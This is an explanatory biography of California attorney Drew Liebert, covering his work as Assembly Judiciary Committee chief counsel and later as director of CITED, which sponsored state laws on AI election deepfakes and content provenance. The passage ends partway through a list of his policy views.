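# Drew Liebert: Career from California Assembly Judiciary Counsel to Director of CITED

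## Who is Drew Liebert, and how did they come to work on legislation?

Drew Liebert is a California attorney who spent more than two decades on the staff of the state Legislature. For 18 of those years, Liebert was chief counsel (the senior staff lawyer) of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, the lower-house committee that reviews bills on civil law, courts, family law and liability. They later became the founding director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which the advocacy organization California Common Cause launched in November 2023 to counter the threat that AI and disinformation pose to elections. Since April 2024, Liebert has also sat on the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, now called CalPrivacy.

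Liebert sits on the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, whose *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November 5 and 6 lists Liebert among the five members. Liebert was still CITED's director on October 17, 2025, the date of an opinion article by Liebert and Harris (2025), *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*. By February 4, 2026, John Bennett was director and signed in that role when Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) wrote to four committee chairs to object to a ballot measure on children and AI.

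Liebert has also served on the board of California Common Cause. Common Cause's undated web page *Our People* lists them as a California board member and gives their CITED and CalPrivacy roles, so it must date from April 2024 or later. For a time, then, Liebert sat on the board while directing the organization's project, CITED. They had already served an earlier five-year stint, part of it as vice chair, according to Common Cause's *Our Board*.

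### Education and work before 1996

Liebert earned a bachelor's degree at UC Berkeley, where they were elected to the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, a master's in public policy at the Claremont Graduate School, and a law degree at Berkeley. Common Cause lists the degrees in that order, which may be the order in which Liebert earned them. Only the law degree has a date, which is 1984 according to an August 2002 interview in the Judicial Council of California's newsletter, *The Capitol Connection* (2002).

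Liebert was also a Coro Foundation Fellow in Public Affairs. Coro places fellows in working political organizations and does not award a degree. Kristin Nimmers, a later fellow who also joined the Common Cause board, spent a year on consulting projects for campaigns, nonprofits and government agencies around the San Francisco Bay. The work included a study of police hiring in San Francisco and lobbying in Sacramento, the state capital. Liebert's fellowship was earlier and may have been different.

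Little is on record about Liebert's career before 1996 beyond three job descriptions. According to the Judicial Council's newsletter, Liebert worked as a private attorney, a lobbyist and a consultant (the Legislature's usual term for a policy aide) to State Senator Gary Hart. The newsletter gives no dates, clients or subjects. The private practice must have come after Liebert's 1984 law degree, while the lobbying and the work for Hart could have come before or after the degree. According to Common Cause, Liebert practiced law before working in the Legislature. These early jobs help explain the later career, because Liebert had both worked for a legislator and lobbied legislators before supervising a committee's lawyers.

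Common Cause and CalPrivacy both say Liebert was named "California Lawyer of the Year", but neither gives a year or a reason. The most likely candidate is the annual award from *California Lawyer* magazine. Akin Gump's *Rex Heinke Named Among California Lawyers of the Year* (2010), a law firm's notice about two of its own winners, reports that 44 attorneys received the award in 2010. That was the fourteenth time it was given, which would put the first in 1997. If this is the right award, Liebert received it after becoming chief counsel and was one of several dozen winners rather than the only one in the state.

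Alongside legislative work, Liebert has taught about politics and the Legislature at Santa Clara University's law school and the Panetta Institute for Public Policy.

### A timeline, and where the biographies differ

The main thing missing from the record is when Liebert stopped being chief counsel. He started in 1996, according to the 2002 interview. CalPrivacy says he held the post for 18 years, which is consistent with the almost two decades given by Common Cause and by *Drew Liebert*, an author page at Tech Policy Press. None of these three sources gives an end date, but 18 years from 1996 would put it around 2014.

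Liebert's next job, chief of staff to the Senate Majority Leader, is undated. CalPrivacy's total of "over two decades" in staff leadership leaves at least two years for that job and any other senior staff posts. That minimum is far short of the roughly nine years between 2014 and CITED's launch.

The other conflicts are easier to settle:

- **The name of CITED.** The author page calls it the California *Institute* of Technology and Democracy. This is nearly the original name. Common Cause announced the project as the California Institute for Technology and Democracy, and KCBS Radio used the same words in its report on the launch. "Initiative" came later. The author page, which has no date, also gives Liebert's directorship as current, although Bennett held that title by February 2026.
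- **Founder or founding director.** Tech Policy Press' *Jonathan Mehta Stein* credits Stein, then executive director of California Common Cause, with founding CITED. KCBS Radio called Stein one of its co-founders. Liebert was the first person to run it.
- **Who made the board appointment.** CalPrivacy names Mike McGuire, then President pro Tempore (leader) of the state Senate. IAPP's *New member of the CPPA board appointed*, a notice from the privacy profession's main association, names the Senate Rules Committee. The President pro Tempore chairs that committee, so these are two descriptions of one decision.

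| Date | Role or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Law degree, UC Berkeley | Judicial Council of California |
| Before 1996, undated | Private attorney, lobbyist, consultant to State Senator Gary Hart | Judicial Council of California |
| 1996 | Becomes chief counsel, Assembly Judiciary Committee | Judicial Council of California |
| About 2014 (calculated) | Leaves that post after 18 years | CalPrivacy |
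| Undated | Chief of staff to the Senate Majority Leader | CalPrivacy |
| From November 2023 at the earliest | Founding director of CITED | Tech Policy Press |
| April 2024 | Joins the CalPrivacy board | CalPrivacy |
| October 17, 2025 | Latest dated source with Liebert as CITED director | Liebert and Harris |
| February 4, 2026 | John Bennett signs as CITED director | Bennett and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Still on the CalPrivacy board | California Privacy Protection Agency |

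### How a California bill becomes law

Liebert has worked on state law from three positions: committee lawyer, outside sponsor and regulator. Each comes in at a different stage.

A bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and carries it through both houses, the Assembly and the Senate. The idea often comes from someone else, and an outside group that proposes a bill and works for its passage is called its sponsor. For example, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks authored the California AI Transparency Act of 2025, and CITED sponsored it. Committees can also author bills, and public bodies can sponsor them. In 2002 the Assembly Judiciary Committee carried a bill on jury fees and other points of civil procedure sponsored by the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of the state's courts.

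The house's Rules Committee then refers the bill to one or more policy committees based on its subject. The California State Assembly's *Consent Agenda* (2014) for March 28 of that year lists a batch of these referrals for approval together as routine business. Bills on AI safety now go mostly to the Judiciary Committee and a privacy and consumer protection committee in each house, the four committees whose chairs Bennett and colleagues addressed.

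Liebert told the Judicial Council's newsletter in 2002 that a policy committee makes the first judgment on a bill's merits, decides which issues deserve attention and how to fix the drafting, and carries out what the majority in the house wants. For this work, members rely on the bill analysis, a public report that the committee's staff write before the hearing. The minority party's counsel prepares a separate analysis for its own members.

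The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2010) of Senate Bill 1166 is a good example of the committee's work during Liebert's years as chief counsel, whichever staff member drafted it. Existing law required companies and agencies to notify people after a data breach but did not prescribe what the notice should contain. Senator Joe Simitian's bill called for plain language, a list of the kinds of information exposed, and a copy to the Attorney General when a breach affected more than 500 Californians. The analysis sets out the existing law, the proposed change, the supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and the one remaining opponent, the California Hospital Association. It also covers the governor's veto of an identical bill the year before. He had called that bill unnecessary, even though amendments had by then apparently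 removed all registered opposition.

The hospitals wanted an exemption because federal law already required similar notices from them. The committee's staff compared the two sets of requirements, found them "remarkably similar", and recommended a narrower change, under which a hospital whose notice met the federal content rules would count as meeting the state's content rules too. Committee lawyers have no vote, but they influence bills through suggestions like this one, which bill authors often accept before the debate starts. In one Assembly Judiciary hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a California news organization, Brian Maienschein began his argument for a bill on sexual assault victims by accepting "the amendments as proposed in the analysis".

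Sponsors also speak publicly at the same hearing, but only briefly. In the hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes apiece. Everyone else could give only a name, an organization and a position. An active group therefore works on many bills. CalMatters' *California Initiative for Technology & Democracy*, a page that tracks the group's advocacy, lists three different people speaking for CITED on three bills in Judiciary hearings on July 15, 2025. Sponsors do most of their work outside the hearings, drafting, gathering allies and negotiating amendments with the author and the committee's staff.

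After a bill passes its policy committee, it goes to the Appropriations Committee if it would cost the state money, then to a vote of the full house. It then goes through the same stages in the other house. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, shows how quickly one 2014 Assembly bill moved. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 10–0 on April 29. Appropriations put it on the "suspense file", a holding list for bills with significant costs, on May 14 and released it 17–0 on May 23. The full Assembly approved it 77–0 on May 27, and by June 5 it was before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

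Many bills do not get that far. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2013-2014 Bill Summaries* lists some as "Dead, Asm. Judiciary", including one on how courts calculate attorneys' fees. Others passed the committee but were later rewritten. The Senate turned one, on provisional law licenses for military spouses, into a bill on an unrelated subject. Bills that pass both houses go to the governor, who signs or vetoes them. In that session the governor signed a bill letting the state Supreme Court admit immigrants without legal status to practice law, and vetoed one that would have strengthened the State Bar's tools against people practicing law without a license.

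After a bill is signed, an agency often has to work out the details of what the law requires in practice. CalPrivacy writes regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's main consumer privacy law, and under the Delete Act, which covers data brokers. It also audits and investigates businesses and can fine them. Voters created the agency in 2020 by passing Proposition 24, a ballot measure, which is the alternative to a bill for making a statute in California.

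Board members vote on what the agency does, a power that neither a chief counsel nor a sponsor has over a bill. Under the November 2026 agenda, Liebert and the other four members could decide whether to move amendments to nine sections of the privacy regulations into formal rulemaking. Among other things, the amendments covered opt-out preference signals, the browser settings that tell every website a person visits not to sell their data. The agenda also included the agency's own legislative proposals, for which CalPrivacy, like any sponsor, needs a legislator willing to be the author.

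## What did Liebert do in the California Legislature?

For most of their years in the Legislature, Liebert ran the legal staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee. According to the committee's *2001-2002 Bill Summary* (2002), it received 414 bills over that two-year session, on subjects as varied as toxic mold, adoption and the ethics of arbitrators. Its four lawyers were Liebert, Kevin Baker, Saskia Kim and Kathy Sher, which meant roughly a hundred bills per lawyer.

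Of those bills, 247 became law and the governor vetoed 19. Another 74 did not get past the committee, and 71 failed at some other point in the Legislature.

### What a chief counsel does

Work on a bill starts when the Rules Committee refers it to the Judiciary Committee. Each of the Judiciary Committee's lawyers covers particular areas of law, while the chief counsel tries to know "a little bit about all the issues", as Liebert told the Judicial Council of California in the August 2002 interview. All of them take instructions from the chair and vice chair.

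The bill analysis comes next, and people still use it long after the vote. According to the National Law Review, California committees rarely discuss a bill's wording, and the journals of the two houses do not record debate in detail. Anyone arguing years later about what the Legislature meant therefore relies mainly on the committee's analysis or on the floor analysis, which is written later for the full house and generally draws on the committee's.

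Staff also negotiate over bills, and the chief counsel often speaks for the chair, who cannot take up every bill in person. In Liebert's account, that meant telling legislators and their aides what changes a bill needed, or that the committee was unlikely to support it at all. Staff sometimes wrote the changes themselves. In the 2010 data-breach analysis, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff drafted the entire clause for hospitals, specified the page and line where it would go, and suggested that members "may wish to discuss" it with the author. Deadlines give the chair some leverage, since the committee's 2025–26 rules require authors to submit substantive amendments at least 11 days before the hearing unless the chair makes an exception. The deadline may have been different in Liebert's time.

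The chief counsel has no vote at the hearing, cannot force an author to accept an amendment, and cannot protect a bill from the other house or the governor. The job has little security, because committee staff serve at the pleasure of the chair and house leadership. Liebert said the counsel's first duty was to the priorities of the chair and the majority party, and that the task was to "implement the vision" of that party, which Liebert shared.

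When the interviewer asked about writing objective analyses, Liebert agreed that there was a tension between presenting the facts wherever they led and setting out a clear policy position. Staff had to do both, and Liebert thought a good analysis did so openly. The minority's counsel, Mark Redmond, had been there for more than a dozen years, and Liebert said their close relationship was key to making the committee run smoothly.

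### What Liebert said about the courts and term limits

When asked which issues had mattered most, Liebert first named the trial court funding reforms, which made the state rather than the counties mainly responsible for paying for trial courts. That effort began in earnest in 1997, soon after Liebert became chief counsel, and Liebert remembered it as "a trial by fire". The runners-up included employment discrimination, child and spousal support, tobacco liability, jury reform and personal privacy, but Liebert did not mention technology as such.

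The interview was friendly. The courts' lobbying office published the newsletter, and its editorial board included Ray LeBov and Kate Howard, two of the people Liebert praised for their work on court funding. Liebert was blunter about term limits. Before term limits, a committee chair might stay for a decade, but Liebert had worked for four chairs since 1996: Martha Escutia, Sheila Kuehl, Darrell Steinberg and Ellen Corbett. Each had time to pursue only a couple of issues.

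Liebert thought this had weakened the Legislature against the governor and the courts, since "knowledge, history and long-term relationships are power". It had affected staff too, as senior aides used to have well over ten years in the building and now typically had two or three. Liebert believed the judiciary committees had done better than most at keeping their lawyers, but of the three that the Assembly Judiciary Committee (2000) listed under him in October 2000, only Kim was still listed by January 2003.

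Liebert stayed for 18 years. Their reasoning suggests that some of the influence lost by chairs with short tenures should have passed to a chief counsel who remembered the last several rounds of a dispute, though they did not say so in the interview.

The conversation also covered how far judges should get involved in legislation. The Judicial Council has a constitutional duty to make recommendations to the governor and Legislature, but it belongs to a separate branch of government. Liebert said that nobody had drawn the line clearly, and gave the fight over "secret settlements" as an example. These agreements end a lawsuit on condition that the evidence stays confidential, which can hide a dangerous product from the public. Escutia, Steinberg and Assemblymember Joe Simitian all carried bills on them in 2001 and 2002. The committee's summary calls the issue one of the hardest of the session,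 because companies also had a legitimate interest in protecting sensitive business information.

Liebert worked closely with Gene Wong, their counterpart on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and singled out arbitration reform as a joint success. The Assembly committee's 2001–2002 list includes six Assembly bills on private judging companies, covering matters such as fees, ethics and financial conflicts of interest. A separate law by Escutia required the Judicial Council to write ethics rules for arbitrators. In July 2002, the national bodies that arbitrate investors' complaints against stockbrokers refused to comply and sued in federal court.

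### Privacy and technology bills

The committee's lawyers signed their own analyses. Thomas Clark signed the 2010 data-breach analysis, and Kevin Baker signed one on reading records in 2011. Both apparently worked under Liebert at the time, so the bills below show what the committee did during Liebert's tenure rather than what Liebert wrote.

Privacy was already a large part of the committee's work by 2002. Its list for that session has more than twenty measures under "Privacy Rights", including Senate Bill (SB) 1386, which created the state's data-breach notice law, and Joe Simitian's Assembly Bill (AB) 2297, on website privacy policies. In announcing a May 7 committee hearing on AB 2297, Simitian's office (2002) said the bill would require anyone collecting personal information online to post a policy on what they collected and shared, follow that policy, and notify people if their information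 might have been compromised. The bill passed both houses, but the governor vetoed it, according to *AB 2297*, a page from Simitian's office.

Simitian tried again that December with AB 68. According to Plural Policy, a legislative tracking service, the Assembly sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee and a business committee in March 2003, and Simitian amended it within days. Governor Gray Davis signed it that October. According to *Simitian Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law* (2003), from Simitian's office, it required commercial sites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy conspicuously and made it unlawful to violate that policy. Most legitimate businesses already posted policies, so the duty to follow them may have mattered more to those businesses.

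The committee changed another Simitian bill much more visibly. Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips can transmit the data on an identity card to a reader some distance away without the holder noticing. In 2005, Simitian, by then a senator, proposed SB 682, which would have banned the chips from some identity documents. RFID Journal's *Amended Calif. Bill Softens RFID Restrictions* (2005) reports that the committee proposed a three-year moratorium instead, Simitian accepted it, and the bill passed 6–3, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against.

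The text then moved into SB 768, where it replaced a bill on fish farming, according to RFID Journal's *Calif. RFID Bill Assumes New Identity*. By the time the bill reached Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger in 2006, it required privacy and security protections for government documents with RFID chips and made it a crime to steal someone's information with a reader, according to *SB 768*, a page from Joe Simitian's office. The committee had softened the bill enough to keep it moving, but Schwarzenegger vetoed it. Renee Boucher Ferguson of the technology magazine eWEEK reported his objection that it could keep agencies from buying technology that would save money and improve service.

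In 2009, the committee considered AB 524, a bill on paparazzi by Assembly Speaker Karen Bass. Existing law let people sue a photographer who trespassed, or used equipment such as a powerful lens, to record their private lives, but it expressly exempted anyone who later sold or published the picture. Most paparazzi work independently and sell their pictures, so publishers could buy them without being liable under the statute. Bass's bill would have made sellers and publishers liable if they actually knew that someone had obtained the material illegally.

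This analysis illustrates the tension Liebert described. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff called the bill important in their opening sentence and remarked that the paparazzi seemed to have fewer and fewer defenders. But they also discussed at length whether the state could punish someone for publishing true information that another person had obtained unlawfully. They singled out three cases, including *Shulman v. Group W Productions*, a 1998 California Supreme Court decision. A television crew had put a microphone on a nurse in a rescue helicopter and broadcast a conversation with an injured patient. The court let the patient sue over the recording but held that the broadcast covered a matter of legitimate public concern. The ruling was awkward for a bill aimed at publishers, and the staff described it in detail.

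Baker's analysis of SB 602, the Reader Privacy Act of 2011, is the fullest account of a technology bill from these years. California law protected library records but not the records of bookshops or e-book services, which could collect detailed information about what people read. The Assembly Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and that the state constitution separately guarantees privacy.

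Under the bill, a book service generally could not give reading records to the government without a court order. To get one, criminal investigators would need:

- probable cause
- a compelling interest in the records
- no less intrusive way of getting the information
- notice to the provider, with a chance to contest the request
- notice to the reader, unless there was good reason to delay it

Other government bodies would not need probable cause. There were exceptions for emergencies involving death or serious injury, and for crimes against the provider or the reader.

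The California District Attorneys Association raised concerns about federal search-warrant law and the rules of evidence. The bill's author, Senator Leland Yee, accepted amendments to address them, including one that preserved search warrants in child sexual exploitation cases. Baker also pointed out that nothing in the bill stopped a bookseller from passing reading records to marketers, who might want them more than the government did. The committee passed the bill 8–2, and the governor signed it on October 2, 2011, according to Plural Policy's *SB 602*.

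### Civil legal aid, and how staff changed a divorce bill

Staff could also promote an idea long before it became a bill. California's Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act, AB 590, authored by committee chair Mike Feuer, set up pilot projects to provide lawyers for low-income people in serious civil cases. *California First State to Enact a Civil Gideon Right* (2010), an article excerpted on a legal blog, credits Baker, by then the committee's deputy chief counsel, with five years of work promoting the idea. The excerpt does not mention Liebert.

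Schwarzenegger signed the bill on October 11, 2009, according to a newsletter by NCCRC (2009), a coalition that campaigns for a right to counsel in civil cases. The article overstates the law by calling it a right to counsel. A $10 increase in some court fees paid for the law's projects, and local legal aid groups and courts had to apply for the money. The Judicial Council of California's *Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act (AB 590)* lists projects including ones for housing cases in Sacramento and Yolo counties and child custody cases in Los Angeles.

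AB 1522, a 2012 family law bill, shows how an analysis could alter a proposal. The bill came from a San Diego divorce in which the husband had gone to prison for six years for a violent sexual felony against his wife. Because she earned over $11,000 a month and he earned about $400, the judge ordered her to pay him $1,000 a month in support, suspended while he was in prison, and $47,000 in attorney's fees.

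The law already barred spousal support for anyone convicted of trying to murder their spouse or soliciting the murder. Assemblymember Toni Atkins proposed extending the bar to violent sexual felonies. Her bill would also have stopped people convicted of any of these crimes from getting attorney's fees from the spouse they had harmed. Two groups of prosecutors sponsored it.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff explained that family courts award attorney's fees because, when one spouse has most of the money, the other may be unable to hire a lawyer, and the judge then hears only one side properly. They accepted that the convicted spouse should lose this help in the divorce itself, but the ban as drafted would also apply to later disputes. They gave the example of a convicted parent who had served the sentence and reformed, while the other parent had become unfit to care for the children.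 If the first parent went to court to protect the children, the judge could not award fees even if they were warranted.

Atkins agreed to an amendment before the hearing on March 20. The amendment would let a judge award fees in a later case about child custody, visitation or child support, but only after the convicted spouse had finished the prison term, and only in extraordinary circumstances where justice and the children's interests compelled it. The judge would have to give reasons.

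The Association of Certified Family Law Specialists had wanted much more. It objected to taking away judges' discretion over support, and gave the example of someone who pleaded guilty early in a marriage that lasted another 25 years and would lose their share of the injured spouse's pension, including what was earned after the conviction. The amendment did not change those rules. As with the hospitals in 2010, the staff responded to a broad objection with a narrow exception for the part they found convincing.

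### Chief of staff to the Senate Majority Leader

Liebert later moved from the Assembly to the Senate as chief of staff to the Majority Leader. CalPrivacy, Tech Policy Press and IAPP all mention the job, but none names the senator or connects Liebert with a particular bill there. According to CalPrivacy's biography, Liebert's technology work was in the earlier Assembly job, where Liebert and the committee's other lawyers advised on "many of the major technology–related measures" before the Legislature.

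## What has Liebert done as director of CITED?

As director of CITED, Liebert worked on bills as a sponsor outside the Legislature. CITED sponsored a package of four bills in 2024 and a fifth bill, AB 853, in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed three of them, and a federal court has blocked two of those three.

### How CITED started

CITED launched in November 2023, a year before a presidential election. Jonathan Mehta Stein of California Common Cause explained the reasons for the launch in a CalMatters guest commentary, *Californians want lawmakers to safeguard elections from artificial intelligence*. He imagined a robocall in Joe Biden's voice giving out false polling places, and a fake video of an elections official admitting that voting machines could be hacked. He thought that Congress was unlikely to act in time and that Sacramento had no nonpartisan authority on the subject. Within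 months, a robocall using a fake Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

Stein relied heavily on a poll by UC Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies, in which 84% of California voters said they worried about the dangers that disinformation, deepfakes and AI pose to democracy. Nearly three in four said the state had a responsibility to act. These results show strong support for state action, though not for any particular bill. CITED's advisers included former legislators from both parties, former trust and integrity executives from the largest social media companies, and academics who study cybersecurity.

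It is unclear exactly when or why Liebert became director. The earliest evidence is from the summer of 2024, when California Common Cause's *Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Score Major Legislative Win* quoted Liebert as director. The choice of Liebert is not surprising, given Liebert's years as chief counsel and on the Common Cause board. Liebert came closest to stating a motive in that release, saying that California had benefited enormously from its technology companies and now had "an ethical obligation to act in defense of our democracy".

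According to CITED's *Our Agenda*, the group advises policymakers, educates voters and community leaders, and provides analysis for the press. Its interests soon spread beyond elections. CalMatters records a CITED position on 43 bills, including ones on children's companion chatbots, data brokers, AI auditors and data centers' water use. People other than Liebert usually spoke for the group in public. CalMatters' list of lobbyists' testimony shows Ken Wang, Mariko Yoshihara, David Evan Harris and Leora Gershenzon making the group's ten most recent appearances, from July 2025 to August 2026.

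### The 2024 bills

All three Assembly bills in the 2024 package went through the Assembly Judiciary Committee, where Liebert used to work, according to California Common Cause's *Bills to Address AI’s Threats to Elections Clear First Hurdles*.

AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, applied to people who distribute deceptive election material. *AB 2839*, a fact sheet from Pellerin's office, describes a ban on AI-generated or manipulated communications that mislead voters about candidates, voting procedures or election equipment. The ban covered mailers, robocalls, television advertisements and similar material for 120 days before an election, and also for 60 days afterward if the material was about election officials or voting systems. Candidates could still use AI to show themselves doing something they had not done if they labeled the result. The bill also created a faster court process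 for ordering violators to stop.

Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 2655 required large online platforms that received a complaint to remove the most deceptive election deepfakes and label less malicious ones as manipulated, according to his office's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*. Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to enforce these requirements.

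The fourth bill, alongside AB 3211 on provenance data, was Senator Steve Padilla's SB 1228. It would have made social media companies label influential users who did not provide basic identity information as "identity unverified". The bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee but was no longer on CITED's list by the summer and did not become law.

Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17, 2024. In California Common Cause's *Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Laws to Address Unregulated AI’s Threat to Democracy*, Liebert called CITED's bills the "most nuanced, balanced, and forward-looking attempts" in the country to protect democracy from digital threats. Stein had called the same package "the most nuanced and most aggressive attempt" that spring. Both quotes come from press releases and are little evidence of what Liebert personally thought of the bills' details.

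### The court challenge to the deepfake laws

Christopher Kohls sued the state the day Newsom signed the bills. He had used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make a video in which she seemed to call herself a diversity hire. Elon Musk had shared it in July 2024 and said two days later that it was satire. Kohls attached the Legislature's analyses of both bills, including the Assembly Judiciary Committee's, to his complaint.

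Others brought their own challenges, including X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. They had two main arguments:

- The laws violated the First Amendment, because they restricted political speech, including parody, according to its content.
- Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, overrode AB 2655.

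Judge John A. Mendez accepted the First Amendment argument against AB 2839 and blocked most of the law in October 2024, a month before the presidential election. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 under Section 230.

The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Kohls, Rumble, The Babylon Bee and a fourth challenger, Kelly Chang Rickert, responded jointly in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), while X Corp. filed its own *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026) argued in an outside brief that AB 2655 directly compels platforms' decisions as publishers. The parties and their supporters were still filing in March 2026, and both laws remained blocked that June.

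The bills' supporters had expected the First Amendment objection. Pellerin's office argued that AB 2839 was narrowly tailored because it applied only for a limited time around elections, and Berman's office made a similar argument for AB 2655. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the laws restricted too much speech, but it doesn't help with Section 230, which has no exception for election season. In July 2025 and August 2026, CITED sent witnesses to hearings on AB 502, another bill about deceptive media in election advertisements.

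### Provenance: a broad bill, then a narrower one

CITED's other approach was to tell people where an image came from and let them judge it. AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, was the first attempt. Dean Ball, then an AI policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, criticized the Assembly-passed version in *California's Other Big AI Bill*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He sympathized with the bill's aims but thought it had four serious problems.

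The first was breadth, since the bill applied to every generative AI model distributed in California, whatever its size or purpose. A graduate student's model for predicting DNA sequences would have had to watermark its output, which could mean altering the sequence itself. Before every conversation, chatbots would have had to get users to acknowledge that they were talking to an AI.

Second, watermarks had to be as difficult to remove "as possible". Ball pointed out that this standard would rise whenever someone invented a watermark that was harder to remove, even if the new one damaged privacy or was hard to use.

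He also thought developers of open models could not comply. They would have had to keep a public database of digital fingerprints for any output that people might mistake for human work, but they cannot see what users generate on their own computers. Sites such as Hugging Face, which host models for download, could have offered only models that watermarked their output.

The last problem was that people could easily remove the data by taking a screenshot of an AI-made picture, which would look the same as the original. If platforms then labeled the screenshot as authentic, the law would have helped the person who made the fake. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, a shorter version of the essay, Ball advised Wicks to shelve the bill and return the next year with a narrower one.

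AB 3211 cleared the Senate Appropriations Committee but did not become law. The Legislature passed a more modest bill by Senator Josh Becker, SB 942, which required large AI companies to put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems produce. In 2025 Wicks carried AB 853, which added duties for platforms and camera makers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of an early version of AB 853, describes the industry's objections. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that only a handful of cameras could record provenance data by default and that perhaps no video camera could. They wanted the requirement phased in, with each manufacturer obliged to offer just one product that had the feature. They also warned that rigid rules could sideline the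 standards companies were already developing, and that a law aimed at large platforms would not cover the fringe sites least likely to cooperate.

The committee's staff suggested giving device makers more time and not requiring platforms to keep data that could easily identify a user. The final law largely did both, but it did not adopt the one-product proposal, so the rule covers every new device. John Bennett, who signed the analysis, appears to be the same John Bennett who later succeeded Liebert at CITED. If so, CITED twice chose a director who had worked on committee staff.

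Newsom approved the bill on October 13, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The bill also moved the AI companies' deadline from January 1 to August 2, 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2025), and created duties for sites that host AI models.

### What happens to one AI-made image

Suppose someone uses a popular image generator to make a picture of a candidate taking a bribe, then posts it on a large social network. Under AB 853, as Newsom signed it, this is what should happen:

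1. **Creation, from August 2, 2026.** If the generator has more than a million monthly users, its developer must put hidden data in the file. The data give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The developer must also offer the user a visible label and provide a free tool for checking images.
2. **Upload, from January 1, 2027.** If the network has more than two million monthly users, it must check the file for provenance data in a widely adopted format. It may not knowingly strip the data out if it can technically avoid doing so.
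3. **Display, from January 1, 2027.** The network must show users that a generative AI system made or substantially altered the picture, and name the system. A user must be able to inspect the rest of the data.
4. **Comparison with real photographs, from January 1, 2028.** New cameras and phones sold in California must embed provenance data by default, so a genuine picture of the candidate could carry its own record.

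AB 2655 could have forced the network to take the picture down, whereas AB 853 leaves it up and only requires the network to give users information about it. That probably makes AB 853 easier to defend in court, although a company could still object to having to display the information.

The process also depends on the provenance data surviving. Someone who screenshots the picture before posting it would usually defeat steps 2 and 3, as Ball warned. The committee's staff acknowledged this weakness and added that a person can run a real photograph through an AI system to give it a mark that makes it look fake. Provenance data will therefore be most useful for pictures that people share without trying to deceive anyone, and for photographers who want to prove their work is real.

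### The changes of 2026

Two more bills changed these rules before the platforms' duties began. Newsom approved both on September 30, 2026, after Bennett had replaced Liebert, so CITED's positions on them are not evidence of Liebert's views.

AB 2713, also by Wicks, mainly addressed piracy. AB 853 had let platforms meet the inspection requirement by allowing users to download a picture or video with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners feared this would make copying easier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The final text, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), instead lets platforms offer the data alone, in a format that is hard to attach to other content. It also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping the data when users download content. The committee had no formal support or opposition on file,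 but CITED testified at the hearing on April 16. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval 78–0.

Becker's SB 1000 made bigger changes, and CITED did not get everything it wanted. The group took a "support if amended" position, according to a separate analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The final text on CalMatters (2026) shows how its main points fared:

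| Issue | CITED's position | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers with fewer than a million monthly users | Cover them | Covers them |
| Exemption for undefined "interactive experiences" | Remove it | Removes it |
| Leaving "minor modifications", such as cropping, out of provenance data | Reconsider it | Leaves them out |
| Requirement to offer users a visible label | Keep it | Deletes it |

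The most important dispute was over visible labels. CITED said they were the easiest way for consumers to see where something came from. Becker replied that labeling some pictures implies that the rest are authentic, which may be false. TechNet also preferred hidden data and called visible labels unfeasible. Becker has a point, but his argument also applies to the notices that platforms must start showing in January 2027, since a picture without a notice may look genuine too. Because SB 1000 took effect immediately, the requirement to offer a visible label lasted less than two months.

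SB 1000 also restored some of the breadth that Ball had criticized in AB 3211 by requiring small developers to comply if their systems are available to the public in California. But the hidden-data requirement still applies only to images, video and audio, so it does not cover the student with the DNA model. It also applies only as far as is technically feasible, and developers can follow recognized industry standards.

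### Liebert's views on AI law

Liebert gave his views most fully in the October 2025 article he wrote with David Evan Harris, CITED's senior policy advisor. They would have preferred a strong national law, but argued that California had to act because Congress had not and because some in Washington were trying to override state laws that protect users. The usual objection is that one state ends up making rules for everyone. Ball made a version of it in 2024, when he wrote that AB 3211 would probably apply across the United States. Liebert and Harris did not answer that objection, and their case is strongest if the alternative is no law at all.

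They described SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's law on the most powerful AI systems, as "an initial but important effort" to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect whistleblowers. In their view, none of California's new laws came close to the breadth of the European Union's AI Act, and three gaps needed attention in 2026:

- **Location data.** The Legislature had failed to ban the sale of precise location data, which can let anyone, including immigration authorities, follow people to work, worship or a march.
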